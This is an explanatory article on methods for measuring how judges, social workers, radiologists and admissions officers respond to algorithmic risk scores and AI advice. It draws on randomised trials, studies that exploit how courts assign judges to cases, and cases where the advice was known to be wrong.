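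People may cite an algorithm in a decision without having deferred to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, found that judges selectively mentioned risk scores to justify punitive decisions. A judge who had already decided to detain someone could cite a high score, and the court record would look the same as if the score had changed the judge's mind.

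### How often would the judge have agreed anyway?

Researchers can estimate this by hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether arrested people must pay cash bail or can go free after signing a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm, scores the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and the recommendation is based on these scores. The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half.

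| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when it was release on a signature | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The judge made the recommended decision almost 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation, and showing it added only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone who had only the cases in the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the judge deferred to the algorithm three times out of four.

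These figures also give a rough switch fraction, although nobody asked the judge for an initial decision. Without the recommendation, the judge would have disagreed with the algorithm in 30.1% of cases. If the recommendation never moved the judge away from the algorithm's answer, it changed the decision in about 19% of those cases (5.6 ÷ 30.1).

This average may hide opposing effects. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the algorithm made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The trial covered only one judge, so others might respond quite differently.

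### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Whether a bail decision was right depends partly on what the defendant would do if released, which nobody can find out unless the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases they can label right or wrong.

When a judge rejects an algorithm's recommendation to detain someone, the person's later conduct shows whether the algorithm was right. When the judge follows the recommendation, the person is detained, and nobody learns whether they would have stayed out of trouble. Court records therefore can't show the harm from accepting false warnings, which is over-reliance in the single-answer sense, though they can show the harm from ignoring correct ones.

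Hiding recommendations at random partly solves the problem. In the invented example below, a judge decides 100 cases without recommendations and another 100 with them.

| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and committed no offence | 56 | 55 |
| Released and committed an offence | 14 | 11 |
| Detained | 30 | 34 |

Nobody knows how many of the detained people would have offended, so the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown. But because cases were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. With recommendations, the judge released one fewer of these people and so must have needlessly detained one more. The judge also released three fewer people who went on to offend, so the recommendations prevented two mistakes overall.

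Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning and found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. They had to assume that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behavior.

### Judges who see similar defendants

Where no one has run an experiment, researchers can sometimes use the way courts assign cases instead. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's 62 judges worked rotating shifts, so for an arrest at a given time and place, chance largely determined which judge decided the case. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its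 recommendations to detain one, or 18% overall.

To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone. Suppose it would release everyone below a certain risk score. The judges detained some of these people, so nobody knows how all of them would have behaved. But some judges were more lenient than others, which gives a trend to follow:

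| Share of low-scoring defendants released | Share of those released who missed court or were arrested again |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 100% (estimated) | 16% |

In this invented example, the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate is 16%. The researchers would compare it with the rates of judges who release the same share of all defendants as the algorithm would. If one of these judges has a misconduct rate of 19%, that judge's overrides have done more harm than good. The release rates need to match because a strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one, even with no better judgement.

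In the real data, overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding it at random. The better and worse judges overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have shown which judges were using the algorithm well.

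The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that judges were assigned to cases at random. Without it, the researchers could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges, which supports the assumption, but unrecorded differences could remain. The method also assumes that the trend continues to a release rate of 100%. This seems reasonable because many judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants.

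Another assumption is that all the judges have the same aim. By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A judge who also wanted to keep parents out of jail might look unskilled when they actually had a different goal. The results were similar for several definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants, which makes this explanation less likely. If the judges did have only the legal aim, most of them followed the algorithm too little by the average standard.

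### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The bail studies estimate how often professionals follow recommendations and whether this helps overall. To see how professionals respond to wrong advice, researchers need to know when the advice was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examines a case where a technical fault made this possible. In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using an algorithm to score reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. The fault caused some reports to receive the wrong score.

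The researchers later recalculated the scores. Staff had investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged in error. They also seem to have noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

This doesn't prove that staff spotted the errors. They could still read the correct records, so someone who paid no attention to the scores would also have investigated more of the serious cases. But staff didn't ignore the tool altogether. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that deserved a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. These findings suggest that the scores influenced staff without replacing their judgement.

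The 57% is also not a rate of over-reliance, because a "wrong" flag means only that the algorithm should have given a lower score. The child may still have been at risk, and most of the errors were small. The staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would be as good at catching its mistakes.

Newer trials have measured what happens to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers in another American county who discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of 4,681 reports, the teams could see a similar score. The children in those reports later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. Hospitals record these admissions whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the selective labels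 problem doesn't hide the outcome for either group.

The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. A researcher who measured only agreement with the algorithm might have concluded that it had no influence. But the teams' notes suggest that the algorithm changed what they talked about, perhaps because they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

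A similar tool had a more direct effect in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors could see the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell. Evidently, an algorithm can help professionals whether or not it brings their decisions closer to its scores.

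### Hiding advice at random

Hiding advice at random is the most direct way to measure its influence, but it denies some people a tool that might help them. This is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the tool works. If a hospital already has good evidence that an AI finds cancers that doctors miss, hiding the AI's findings would be hard to defend.

There is also a problem with the usual method of hiding advice in some cases and showing it in others. Professionals may change as they use a tool, and they carry those changes into the cases where they don't have it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. They separate four effects, shown here for an invented group of doctors:

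| Effect | Comparison | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of AI, compared with never using it | 80% and 70% | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use of AI, compared with first use | 76% and 80% | −4 points |
| Global | Long use of AI, compared with never using it | 76% and 70% | +6 points |
| Skilling | Losing AI after long use, compared with never using it | 64% and 70% | −6 points |

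If the same doctors had the AI for a random half of their cases, they might adapt about half as much. They would be right in 78% of cases with it and 67% without it. The measured benefit would be 11 percentage points, although the benefit of using the AI all the time is only six. Part of the apparent gain would come from doctors getting worse at working alone.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some professionals have access to the AI throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop at different times. This design separates the four effects but usually makes the estimates less precise, so a trial would need more people. Researchers found no sign that one decision affected the next in the Dane County trial, but their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

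People may also draw conclusions from missing advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw the message "No advice available". The experiment was designed on the assumption that they would find some explanation for the message. A judge might likewise think that a missing score means a case is simple. Telling professionals that advice is shown or withheld at random should reduce this problem, but it also reminds them that they are being studied.

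### Recording a judgement before the advice

A hospital can also ask for a doctor's opinion before showing the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a clinical review, recommends recording the doctor's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes for the worse as well as for the better. This applies the judge-advisor design to ordinary work without withholding the AI from anyone.

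Part of Germany's breast-screening programme already uses this order. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious in the images but the AI classified them as highly suspicious, an alert appeared, which the radiologist could accept or reject. Radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 women and accepted the alerts for 1,077, a switch fraction of 48%. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

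Selective labels are a problem here too, because most women whose radiologist rejected the alert had no further tests. If none of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, radiologists accepted 100% of the correct alerts. If cancer was as common among these women as among those whose alerts the radiologists accepted, there were about 219 more cancers, and radiologists accepted only 48% of the correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should narrow this range.

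The radiologists' first readings were also not fully independent of the AI. Their list of cases already marked the examinations that the AI had classified as normal, so a missing mark hinted that something might be wrong. Radiologists chose when to use the system. Some opened the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, so the alerts they saw came from an unusual selection of cases.

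Asking for a first judgement adds little work when a radiologist would read the scan anyway. It adds much more when the AI is supposed to spare people the task, and staff in a hurry may enter any answer just to see the advice. "Who Goes First?" and later experiments suggest that committing to an answer can also change how people treat the advice that follows.

### Changing what people see

Researchers can compare different ways of presenting advice instead of hiding it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how Kentucky added recommendations in some bail cases while judges continued to receive the same risk predictions. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Since the predictions hadn't changed, the recommendations must have influenced judges in some other way, perhaps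 by protecting them from blame, because a judge could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

Such a comparison is easier to justify than hiding the advice altogether, because everyone gets some advice. But it measures only the effect of the part of the advice that changes. Researchers also can't deliberately show a judge or an admissions officer a worse score for someone, because that could harm that person.

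Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores out of ten to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The researchers had no reason to consider either score inferior.

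Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but this seems to be mostly because officers and models rated the same applicants highly, rather than because officers deferred to the scores. When the models disagreed, showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could still be as high as about 1.1 points. The university admitted about 4% of the applicants in this group, so an effect that size would raise their chances by roughly a quarter.

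This method doesn't require a right answer, so it suits decisions such as admissions, where people disagree about the best choice. But without a right answer, it can't show whether officers rely on the scores too much or too little. And because it compares one score with another, it can't show whether having a score at all changes how officers read an application.

### Inserting cases with known answers

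None of these methods produces many cases in which the advice is known to be wrong. A hospital could create some by adding old scans with a confirmed diagnosis to a radiologist's list and attaching a false AI result to a few of them. If other radiologists read the same scans without AI, comparing the two groups would show how often the false results caused errors. A fairly precise estimate of RSR requires about 100 readings that the radiologists would have got right without AI. Twenty radiologists could provide five each, though five readings are too few to show much about any one radiologist.

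Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment shows how much such a test might reveal. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. But the review warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A test in a hospital would also need far fewer false results than that experiment, or staff would soon learn to distrust the AI and might ignore it when it was right about a real patient.

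Tests that use stored images also leave out the task of taking the scan. The thyroid review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people took ultrasound scans of the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who took the scans. A test that gives everyone the same image can't measure this difference, because the quality of the advice no longer depends on the person receiving it.

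The main ethical requirement is that no real patient receives a false result. Test scans still take time away from waiting patients. Staff should know that their lists may include test scans, although knowing this could make them more careful than usual. The method also works only when people make decisions from files or images, where a test case such as an old scan can go unnoticed. It wouldn't work in a bail hearing, for example, because a court can't add an invented defendant.
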